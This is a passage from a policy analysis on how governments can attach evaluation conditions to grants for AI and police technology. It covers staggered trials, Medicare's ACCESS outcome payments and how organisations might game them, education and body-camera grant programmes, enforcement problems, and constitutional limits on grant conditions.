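Suppose a government creates a $10 million fund for the suspect-search software. The software costs $250,000 per department, so 38 departments can buy it for $9.5 million. The funder keeps the remaining $500,000, or 5 per cent of the fund, for evaluation.

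Divided equally, the evaluation money comes to about $13,000 per department. That would pay for some local validation, but not for a sound study of whether the software helps to solve crimes. Even a free evaluator couldn't overcome the small numbers. Suppose each department has 200 robberies a year and solves 30 per cent of them. If it compares *n* robberies without the software to *n* with it, the margin of error is about

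1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / *n*).

With 200 robberies in each year, the margin of error is 9 percentage points either way. A department might detect a gain as large as the one in Miami, where researchers found that the police's real-time crime centre improved the odds of solving a violent crime by 66 per cent, which would raise a 30 per cent solution rate to about 42 per cent. It would probably miss a gain of 5 points, which could still be worth having.

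If the funder pools the money, half of the 38 departments could have the software for a year while the other half wait. Each group would then have 3,800 robberies, and the margin would shrink to about 2 points. In practice it would be wider, perhaps 4 points, because departments differ in ways that affect all their cases.

Every department can eventually get the software. The funder can collect data from all 38 for six months, then randomly assign each one a starting date.

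| Start of use | New departments | Total with the software | Money not yet spent on software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 10 | 10 | $7.0 million |
| Month 12 | 10 | 20 | $4.5 million |
| Month 18 | 9 | 29 | $2.25 million |
| Month 24 | 9 | 38 | $0 |

At each date, the evaluator compares departments that have started with those still waiting. Just before month 18, the funder would have a year of results from the first ten departments, six months of results from the next ten, and $4.5 million still to spend on software. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the software is useless, as in the earlier example, a reliable result at this point would save $1.8 million on average, more than three times the whole evaluation budget.

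The $500,000 could cover a $60,000 laboratory test before any purchase, $3,000 for each department's local validation ($114,000 in total) and $326,000 for the trial. This is a tight budget compared with the average of $750,000 that the National Institute of Justice planned to spend on each of its new police technology studies. The evaluator would have to rely mostly on records that departments already keep.

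The trial could still go wrong. Departments might share leads with neighbours that are waiting for the software, which would hide some of its benefit. The vendor might release a new version halfway through, so the evaluator would need a record of which version each department was using. The plan also takes 30 months, longer than a COPS Office technology grant lasts, including six months of data collection after the last group starts.

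### Essential grant terms

The terms for this fund could fit on one page:

1. The department will tell the funder about any AI it buys with this money, and about any change of product or purpose before the change takes effect.
2. The city council will vote on the grant as a separate public item, after seeing a written use policy and the yearly cost once the grant ends.
3. The department will supply three years of data on robberies and will start using the software on the date it draws in the lottery.
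4. The funder will pay for the software only after it meets published error limits on the department's own footage, which the vendor must not have seen.
5. The funder will reserve 5 per cent of the fund for evaluation, choose the evaluator and publish the analysis plan before the first department starts.
6. The department's contract with the vendor will give the evaluator access to usage logs and version histories. Neither the department nor the vendor can block publication.
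7. The department will report any wrongful stop, wrongful arrest or data leak involving the software within ten days. An honest report will not reduce the grant by itself.
8. The funder will review the results before paying for each new group of departments. If the software misses the targets in the analysis plan, the funder will cancel the remaining purchases.
9. The funder will publish all results, and a disappointing one will not count against a department's later applications.

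The sixth term has to go into the purchase contract because the vendor doesn't sign the grant. If the funder leaves this until after the sale, the vendor has little reason to agree.

### Where the reformers disagree

The proposals rest on different views of what has gone wrong. Crump and the Policing Project worry mainly that police acquire powerful tools without democratic consent. The Federation of American Scientists focuses on the funding agencies. It wants AI experts on review panels, risk assessments before awards, and powers to recover money or exclude recipients that repeatedly break the rules. It also wants agencies to share applicants' audit and enforcement histories.

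ITIF thinks police adopt useful technology too slowly. It wants the Justice Department to test tools for bias centrally, as the government already does for facial recognition, and to recommend the ones that pass. It would make federal money conditional on cybersecurity and give grants to smaller departments that could then train others. It also wants departments to run pilots and regular audits.

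Most of these ideas are compatible, and each would miss problems that another could catch. A central laboratory can find that software makes more errors for one racial group, but it would not have told Seattle's council that the police were buying a drone. A council vote can stop such a purchase but can't measure error rates. Neither would have revealed that commanders in Chicago were largely ignoring a list of people at risk, which takes a field test to discover.

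The main disagreement is about what should happen while the evidence is missing. EPIC (2022), a privacy group, urged the Justice Department to suspend grants for predictive and biometric police tools until it had finished studying them, and to require proof that a tool doesn't discriminate before police use it. ITIF, responding to calls for bans, argues that departments have to experiment to find out what works. For tools whose likely harms are modest, a fund with random starting dates meets much of both demands, because some departments can experiment while the others wait for the results. This approach is less suitable for a tool that could put innocent people in jail, since the first ten departments would be testing it on the public. Such a tool should first pass a test in which officers don't act on its output.

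### Paying for results

A funder could also pay for results instead of technology. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* describes a large experiment of this kind, which Medicare began on 5 July 2026. Medical organisations that join the ten-year programme treat patients for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, joint pain and depression. They can use AI-guided exercise, remote monitoring or any other technology the law allows, under a doctor's oversight.

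The rates to the end of 2027 appear in CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*. They range from $180 to $420 for a patient's first year, including the patient's 20 per cent share. CMS pays up to half of Medicare's portion month by month and holds back the rest until the year is over. An organisation earns the full amount if at least 50 per cent of its patients meet all their required targets. If *a* is the share of patients who do, the organisation receives

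max(0.5, min(1, *a*/0.5))

of the full payment.

| Patients who meet all targets | Share of full payment |
|---|---|
| 80% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 40% | 80% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% |

(CMS can also cut the payment by up to 25 per cent if too many patients get duplicate care elsewhere. It applies only the larger of the two cuts, and it can expel organisations that perform badly.)

HITECH, by contrast, paid doctors for using electronic records whether or not patients benefited. Under ACCESS, an organisation that buys a useless AI tool gets no extra money for installing it and may lose some of its payment. It therefore has much the same reason to test the tool as the city that paid full price in the earlier example.

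ACCESS also has an independent evaluation with a comparison group, which HITECH lacked. When eligible patients try to join, CMS randomly assigns about 10 per cent of them to a control group, which keeps its usual Medicare care for the next year. A 90:10 split needs about 2.8 times as many patients as an even split to give the same precision, but a national programme may well have enough. But the trial tests the whole payment model, so it won't show which organisation's AI works.

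There are no full-year results yet, because the first patients will not complete their 12 months until July 2027. CMS nevertheless announced an expansion about ten weeks after the launch. *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the programme will add four tracks next spring, including heart failure and giving up tobacco.

Outcome payments also require recipients to measure outcomes well. Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, argues that many American medical practices and health systems lack the means to do so, and that this is a significant reason earlier schemes that tied payment to results had mixed success. PHTI's *CMS's ACCESS Model in Context* (2026) similarly treats good measures and evidence as the foundation for such payments. Paying for outcomes still requires evaluation, since someone has to decide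 what to measure and check the figures.

### How to game an outcome payment

An organisation can choose patients who are likely to succeed. McDermott+'s *Assessing ACCESS* points out that ACCESS payments are flat and don't rise for sicker patients. CMS reduces the problem by accepting either full control of the condition or improvement from the patient's starting point. Someone whose systolic blood pressure starts at 160 can meet the target by reaching 145 rather than getting below 130. But the rules for heart and metabolic conditions have a gap. If another clinician refers a patient, the organisation can collect the higher first-year rate even if all the patient's measures are already on target.

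An organisation can also improve its reported results through timing. For the same conditions, it can submit its final measurements up to 90 days before the year ends, and a later decline doesn't cancel the success. Suppose a patient's systolic pressure averages 135 and varies between readings with a standard deviation of 8. A single reading has a 27 per cent chance of falling below 130. If the organisation takes six independent readings over the 90 days and submits the lowest, the chance rises to 84 per cent, although the patient is no healthier. CMS still collects later readings for audits, so it could catch organisations whose patients regularly get worse after a success. Fixing the date of the final reading or using an average would be simpler.

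CMS accepts some data that patients report themselves, such as their weight and answers to questionnaires about pain or mood. A friendly coach could easily influence these reports, whereas blood tests are harder to manipulate.

The payment formula also creates an incentive to ignore some patients. For an organisation with 1,000 first-year patients on the $360 track, Medicare's share of the full payment is $288,000. When between 25 and 50 per cent of patients meet their targets, each additional success adds $576 to Medicare's payment. Above 50 per cent, further successes earn nothing, so the organisation has no immediate financial reason to help the patients who have not met their targets. CMS plans to publish each organisation's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were, which gives organisations some reason to keep trying.

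CMS counts patients who drop out or lose touch as failures, so organisations can't improve their results by losing patients who do badly. But even an honest organisation can be paid for improvements it didn't cause, because a patient's own doctor may prescribe a better drug or the first reading may have been unusually high. CMS can use the control group to estimate how much of the improvement across the programme would have happened anyway, but this doesn't affect what each organisation is paid.

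These problems would be worse in policing, because the police record many of the outcomes themselves. A department paid for reducing robberies could classify some of them as thefts, and one paid for arrests could arrest more people on weak evidence. The number of gunshot injuries treated in hospitals would be harder to manipulate, but in a single city it varies so much by chance that the payment would depend mostly on luck. For most police tools, it would be safer to pay departments for completing a sound test, whatever the result.

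## Do evaluation conditions work, and what do they cost?

Evaluation conditions can work when the funder also pays for the evaluations and helps recipients design them. An American education fund that did this got sound tests from about three-quarters of its completed projects. Conditions that ask only for a written policy or a report cost less, but funders learn much less from them about whether the money was well spent. Funders seldom take money back, so penalties are most useful when they can be applied before payment.

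### Education grants with a compulsory evaluation

From 2010 to 2016, the US Department of Education's Investing in Innovation Fund (i3) awarded 172 grants worth $1.4 billion to school districts, universities and non-profit organisations. Every recipient had to pay for an independent evaluation. The Smart Policing Initiative has a similar requirement for police departments, but i3 was far larger, and researchers have reviewed most of its evaluations together.

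*Federal Efforts Towards Investing in Innovation in Education Through the i3 Fund* (Goodson, McCormick and colleagues, 2024) examines the 148 grants with completed evaluations. In 94 per cent of them, neither the recipient nor the strategy's developer had collected or analysed the outcome data. The evaluations of 76 per cent met the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, the department's service for judging education research. A third of these earned the top rating, which only a well-run randomised trial can get.

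Only 42 per cent of all other studies that the clearinghouse has rated meet its standards. The requirement to evaluate can't take all the credit for the difference. The department also judged applicants partly on their evaluation plans, and it spent $25 million on expert advice for the evaluators. Of 21 recipients whose first designs were too weak to meet the standards, 14 produced stronger ones after working with the advisers. All but one evaluator also registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to bury bad results or go looking for good ones. (The department did not formally evaluate the advice itself. Abt Associates, the research firm behind the review, appears to have supplied some of it, so the firm had a stake in the programme looking good.)

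The results were mostly disappointing. Only 26 per cent of the evaluations found at least one significant benefit for students and no significant harm.

| Type of grant | Earlier evidence | Completed evaluations | Share with a positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | None needed | 99 | 15% |
| Validation | Some | 40 | 48% |
| Scale-up | Strongest | 9 | 56% |

A strategy without a significant benefit may still have helped a little, and only 68 per cent of the evaluations found that the project had delivered its strategy as planned. Most of the projects trained teachers, so the 26 per cent figure does not predict results for AI, but it is a good reason to test before buying on a large scale. The department's spending averaged about $3.4 million on each new idea and about $18 million on each idea with earlier evidence. Recipients had a financial reason to want a convincing test, because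 good results allowed them to apply for a larger grant, and 38 per cent of those that qualified went on to win one.

The arrangement still had weaknesses. Recipients paid their own evaluators, who may have hoped for more work from them. About two-thirds of the recipients of Scale-up grants left a fairly large number of schools, teachers or students out of the evaluation, often without a clear explanation. The evaluations were also slow, and an AI product could go through many versions before one produced findings. The department made its last awards in 2016, but 24 of the 172 grants had not produced findings by August 2021.

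### Body cameras and written policies

The Justice Department has used a simpler condition for its body-camera grants. In one earlier round, a police department could at first spend only 10 per cent of its award, on planning and writing a policy for the cameras. It got the rest after completing a scorecard that officials used to judge the policy, according to Gov1's *BJA Has $22.5M in Bodycams Program Grants*. The Bureau of Justice Assistance also says on its website that recipients must take a step "before receiving the bulk of their funds".

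Holding back 90 per cent of the money gives a department a strong reason to write the policy, and an official can check a policy in an afternoon. The condition would have helped in Seattle, where the police bought a drone before anyone had set rules for it. How much the condition changed police work is uncertain. A department could pass with a good document and then fail to train its officers to follow it. A scorecard also could not show whether cameras reduce complaints or the use of force, and Milwaukee needed a randomised trial to measure those effects.

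The condition seems to have loosened. In its *BJA FY24 Body-Worn Camera Policy and Implementation Program* (2024), the Bureau of Justice Assistance told applicants that this was "not merely an equipment acquisition program" and made a federal adviser responsible for ensuring that each recipient had a comprehensive policy reflecting broad consultation. A year later, in the *BJA FY25 Body-Worn Camera Policy and Implementation Program*, the bureau still expected recipients to finish the policy with the adviser's help.

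The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *BJA FY 2026 Body-Worn Camera Policy and Implementation Program* asks only for a copy of the final policy. It does not mention a hold on the funds, although the award conditions could still include one. Applicants may propose to evaluate their cameras, but none of the six scored parts of the application calls for an evaluation.

### What governments reported about pandemic money

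In 2021 the American Rescue Plan Act gave state, local and tribal governments $350 billion to help them recover from the pandemic. The money was much more flexible than an earmarked technology fund, but governments could use it to buy police technology for responding to gun violence. They could also spend it on impact evaluations, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Bolster Program Evaluation Work With American Rescue Plan Funds* (2021). States had to file yearly recovery plans, as did cities and counties with more than 250,000 residents. Route Fifty's *What Works?* (2021) reports that these plans were supposed to include the amount going to evidence-based programmes.

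Results for America, a non-profit that promotes the use of evidence in government, and the research firm Mathematica reviewed 200 of the plans, which contained more than 8,300 projects. They chose 24 evidence-based projects and 44 with evaluations as models for other governments, according to Results for America's *New ARP Dashboard Highlights How States, Cities and Counties are Using Data* (2023). These are selected examples, so the true totals could be much higher. But a project could qualify for the group of 44 by describing a clear intention to evaluate, so some of those evaluations may never have happened.

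Results for America's *American Rescue Plan Data & Evidence Dashboard* explains that the reviewers also scored each plan from 0 to 2 on five practices, and that merely mentioning a practice earned 1 point. In a review of states' plans, Results for America credited 72 per cent with work towards equitable outcomes and 68 per cent with public engagement, but only 36 per cent with evidence-based programmes.

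Some entries had very little content. In the *ARPA 2022 Recovery Plan Performance Report*, one local government wrote that many of the organisations it funded were using evidence-based methods "and / or developing program evaluations". It promised to add details once those organisations shared them.

A government could also avoid giving much detail about a purchase. The U.S. Treasury's *SLFRF Compliance and Reporting Guidance* required a written justification for police technology of this kind only if the project cost at least $10 million, so a $500,000 gunshot detector would not have needed one. Governments could also count up to $10 million of their award as a replacement for lost tax revenue and spend it on ordinary services. According to GAO, they could report all of that spending as a single project, even if it covered several activities.

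The Treasury did ask for a lot of other information, such as the number of households a programme helped. Some officials told GAO that the required measures did not always fit how they were using the money, and the Treasury clarified its instructions in November 2023. Officials with dozens of requirements to meet probably fill in the figures that the reporting system requires first, and give an evidence requirement whatever attention is left.

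### A British fund that pays only for evaluation

Britain's Evaluation Accelerator Fund pays for evaluation directly. A unit in the Cabinet Office runs it as a competition for research that could inform government spending or policy. The latest round was worth £6.5 million, and AI was one of its priorities, according to the Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Accelerator Fund (Phase 5)* (2026). The competition gave £4.7 million to 40 projects, about £118,000 each on average. Most of the rest went directly to the What Works Centres, which collect evidence on public policy.

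At least two of the winning projects use AI. The University of Sussex received £218,909 to refine a tool that finds, appraises and summarises evidence on domestic abuse services, and to study its feasibility. The energy department received £90,348 to measure delays in planning local energy projects, and part of the work examines whether AI can extract data from planning documents. Both are early feasibility studies, so they could prevent a bad purchase later, but they won't show whether an AI tool that a public body already uses is worth its cost.

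A project on neighbourhood policing is closer to what a technology fund would need. The London School of Economics received £83,152 for the first wave of a survey of public trust in the police. With support from partners, the researchers will use later waves to compare areas that adopt a new policing programme early with those that adopt it late. They are collecting the baseline while the programme is still rolling out.

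Nobody can spend this money on more licences for the product, which solves one problem with leaving evaluation to the buyer. However, taking part is voluntary, so a department that suspects its new software is useless can choose not to apply, and researchers can do little without its data. The fund would be more effective if a grant condition also required buyers to cooperate.

### Why funders rarely take money back

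The Treasury had trouble enforcing even the simple requirement to report how governments had spent their recovery money. In 2024, 4,272 of about 30,700 recipients missed the deadline, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Relief*. They had received $2 billion of the $324 billion involved, or less than 1 per cent. The Treasury sent them notices and made hundreds of phone calls, and about half of them reported before the next yearly cycle began.

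By January 2025, however, 1,012 recipients had never filed a report. The Treasury's earlier notices had mentioned that recipients might have to return the money, but it did not start formal steps to recover any until then, three years after reporting began. It sent a first recovery notice to 988 recipients, and 339 of them, about a third, had filed a report by the end of March. The notice seems to have prompted these filings, so waiting three years to send it looks like a mistake.

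Treasury officials told GAO that recovering money means sending individual letters, tracking receipts and answering requests for reconsideration, and that the responsible office had few staff. Their procedures allowed them to pursue recipients that had filed one report and then stopped, but they chose not to. GAO recommended that the Treasury say in advance when it would try to recover money, and the Treasury agreed.

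Funders find it harder to punish a city for missing a substantive goal than for missing a report. They can easily tell whether a report has arrived, but a city whose gunshot detector doesn't help can blame the vendor or bad luck, and may not have broken any rule. The city has usually spent the money by then, so repaying the grant would mean cutting services for residents who had no part in the decision. The funder may also have promoted the programme and not want to publicise a failure. These obstacles make it unsurprising that agencies almost never withhold money over substantive requirements, as the Federation of American Scientists observed.

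Penalties are more believable when the funder can impose them easily. The body-camera programme could hold back 90 per cent of a grant simply by not sending it. A fund for AI could withhold the last 10 per cent until the evaluator had received the department's data. On a $250,000 grant that would be $25,000, probably far more than it costs to hand over the records.

Refusing the next grant also costs little, and i3 used the prospect of a larger grant as a reward. Refusal has no effect on a department that doesn't plan to apply again, and it comes too late for the current project. Publishing a list of recipients that have not submitted their results would cost almost nothing. It might embarrass a large city but would have less effect on a village that gets little public attention.

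### Staff time, delay and exclusion

Small recipients have the most trouble with conditions. All but one of the 1,012 governments that never reported were small localities, and 520 of them had received less than $50,000, averaging about $23,000 each. Treasury officials said that such places may rely on temporary staff and volunteers. If three yearly reports took a total of 60 hours at $60 an hour, they would cost $3,600, or about 16 per cent of that average, excluding the cost of any testing.

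| Cost | Remedy | Limit of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reports take staff time | Collect usage figures automatically from the software | Usage figures don't show benefits |
| Paperwork is out of proportion to a small grant | Exempt grants below a set amount | Vendors may price products just below it |
| A review delays a useful tool | Pay for planning first and give the reviewer a deadline | A hurried reviewer may approve anything |
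| Poor departments can't afford to match the grant | Reduce their share or let them count staff time | They have less money at stake |
| Small departments can't run a test | Let them apply jointly and share an evaluator | The average result may not fit every member |

A matching requirement is the hardest of these conditions to get right. The 2026 body-camera programme pays up to $2,000 per camera and requires departments to match every federal dollar with a local one. A department that wants $40,000 for 20 cameras has to find another $40,000, in cash or in kind. By the earlier reasoning about subsidised purchases, paying half the price gives the department a good reason to check whether the cameras are worth having. But the match also shuts out departments that can't find the money, however useful the cameras would be to them. If the funder lowers the match for poor departments, it should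 also pay for more of their testing.

Joint applications can spread the work. The 2024 notice gives the example of a sheriff's office that wants 50 cameras and applies with three small police departments that need 20 between them. The Justice Department had gone further in 2021 by hiring a firm to run a separate body-camera scheme for small, rural and tribal agencies, according to Route Fifty's *DOJ to Help Rural and Tribal Law Enforcement Agencies Buy Body-Worn Cameras* (2021). The firm, Justice & Security Strategies, had helped design and evaluate Operation LASER in Los Angeles. An intermediary can take over much of the paperwork, but if the funder judges it by how many cameras it hands out, it will have little reason to question whether a department needs them.

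Good evaluation is also expensive for small purchases. The i3 fund spent $25 million on advice, or about $145,000 per grant, on top of what recipients paid their evaluators. That is reasonable for a grant of several million dollars, but it is more than many police departments spend on the tool itself. For those departments, the shared test described earlier makes more sense.

Delay does harm if the tool works. A hospital that waits a year for a good sepsis warning may lose patients whom the warning would have saved. Random starting dates reduce this harm but don't remove it, since patients at the last hospital to start still have to wait.

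### What the US Constitution allows

Congress can use grants to encourage policies that it might not be able to order directly. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 per cent of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. But the Court has set limits on this power, and three of them matter for AI grants.

A condition must be clear enough that recipients know what they are agreeing to when they accept the money. It must also relate to the purpose of the spending. In *Dole*, the link was that young people who drink may then drive on the highways. The offer also can't be so large that a state has no real choice. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court ruled that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their existing Medicaid money for refusing to expand the programme. That loss could have exceeded 10 per cent of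 a state's budget.

A requirement to test AI should satisfy all three limits fairly easily. Testing a gunshot detector is closely related to a grant that pays for one, and a city can turn down $431,000 without a crisis. Clear notice takes more care, because a condition like "Recipients must use AI responsibly" could mean almost anything. The funding notice should state which tools need a test, what the test must measure and what happens if the recipient doesn't complete it.

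The agency also needs authority from Congress to impose the condition. It usually has more discretion to set conditions on a competitive grant than on a formula grant.

### Conditions that serve other ends

The Trump administration has used grant conditions mainly for purposes other than evaluation. *The DOJ is doling out local police grants* (Anderson, 2026) reports that recipients of more than $1 billion in police grants must cooperate with federal immigration enforcement. For a body-camera grant, the mayor or another senior official must certify under penalty of perjury that the applicant will comply with federal laws on sharing immigration information. The Justice Department will reject state and local applications without this certificate.

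This condition is strict but cheap to enforce, because the Justice Department applies it before paying. It is still an attestation, like the ones doctors made about their electronic health records, but a false one can lead to prosecution. The department could require an evaluation plan in the same way. The 2026 notice requires police departments seeking cameras to make a promise about immigration, but it does not require them to plan how they will find out whether the cameras work.

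*DOJ's Ideological Hijacking of Public Safety Grants* (Guerra and Pierce, 2026), a memo from the centre-left think tank Third Way, describes further grant conditions concerning diversity programmes, "gender ideology" and vaccine policies. Guerra and Pierce argue that these will deter qualified applicants and reward political conformity over good plans for reducing crime. Chicago and St Paul have sued over conditions on police grants, and a court in Rhode Island blocked conditions on grants for survivors of domestic and sexual violence.

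Some of these terms look weak under the constitutional limits. Guerra and Pierce mention a requirement to comply with future executive orders, and it is hard to see how anyone could have clear notice of those. The link between body cameras and immigration is also loose, although the administration can reply that local police and federal agents often deal with the same people. It is harder to argue that a single camera grant is coercive, because it is a small part of most cities' budgets. Critics also say the department is bypassing Congress's power over spending, an objection that could apply even to a small, clearly worded condition.

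The federal government has also tried to use broadband money to discourage states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have tied $500 million of such money to a pause in enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump pursued a similar idea by executive order, directing the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible, as far as the law allows, for certain money left over from a $42 billion programme to extend internet access.

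States can object that they joined the broadband programme years before this condition existed, and that laws about AI have little to do with laying cable. The administration answers that AI services depend on fast networks, and that differing state laws could hold back both. The states' weakest argument may be that the condition is coercive, because they would lose only leftover money.

The order could reduce scrutiny of AI even though the funding it affects is for broadband. Some state AI laws require companies to assess their systems for risks such as discrimination. If the Commerce Department counted such a law as onerous, a state might repeal it to keep its broadband money. Hospitals and public agencies that buy those systems would then have less information about them.
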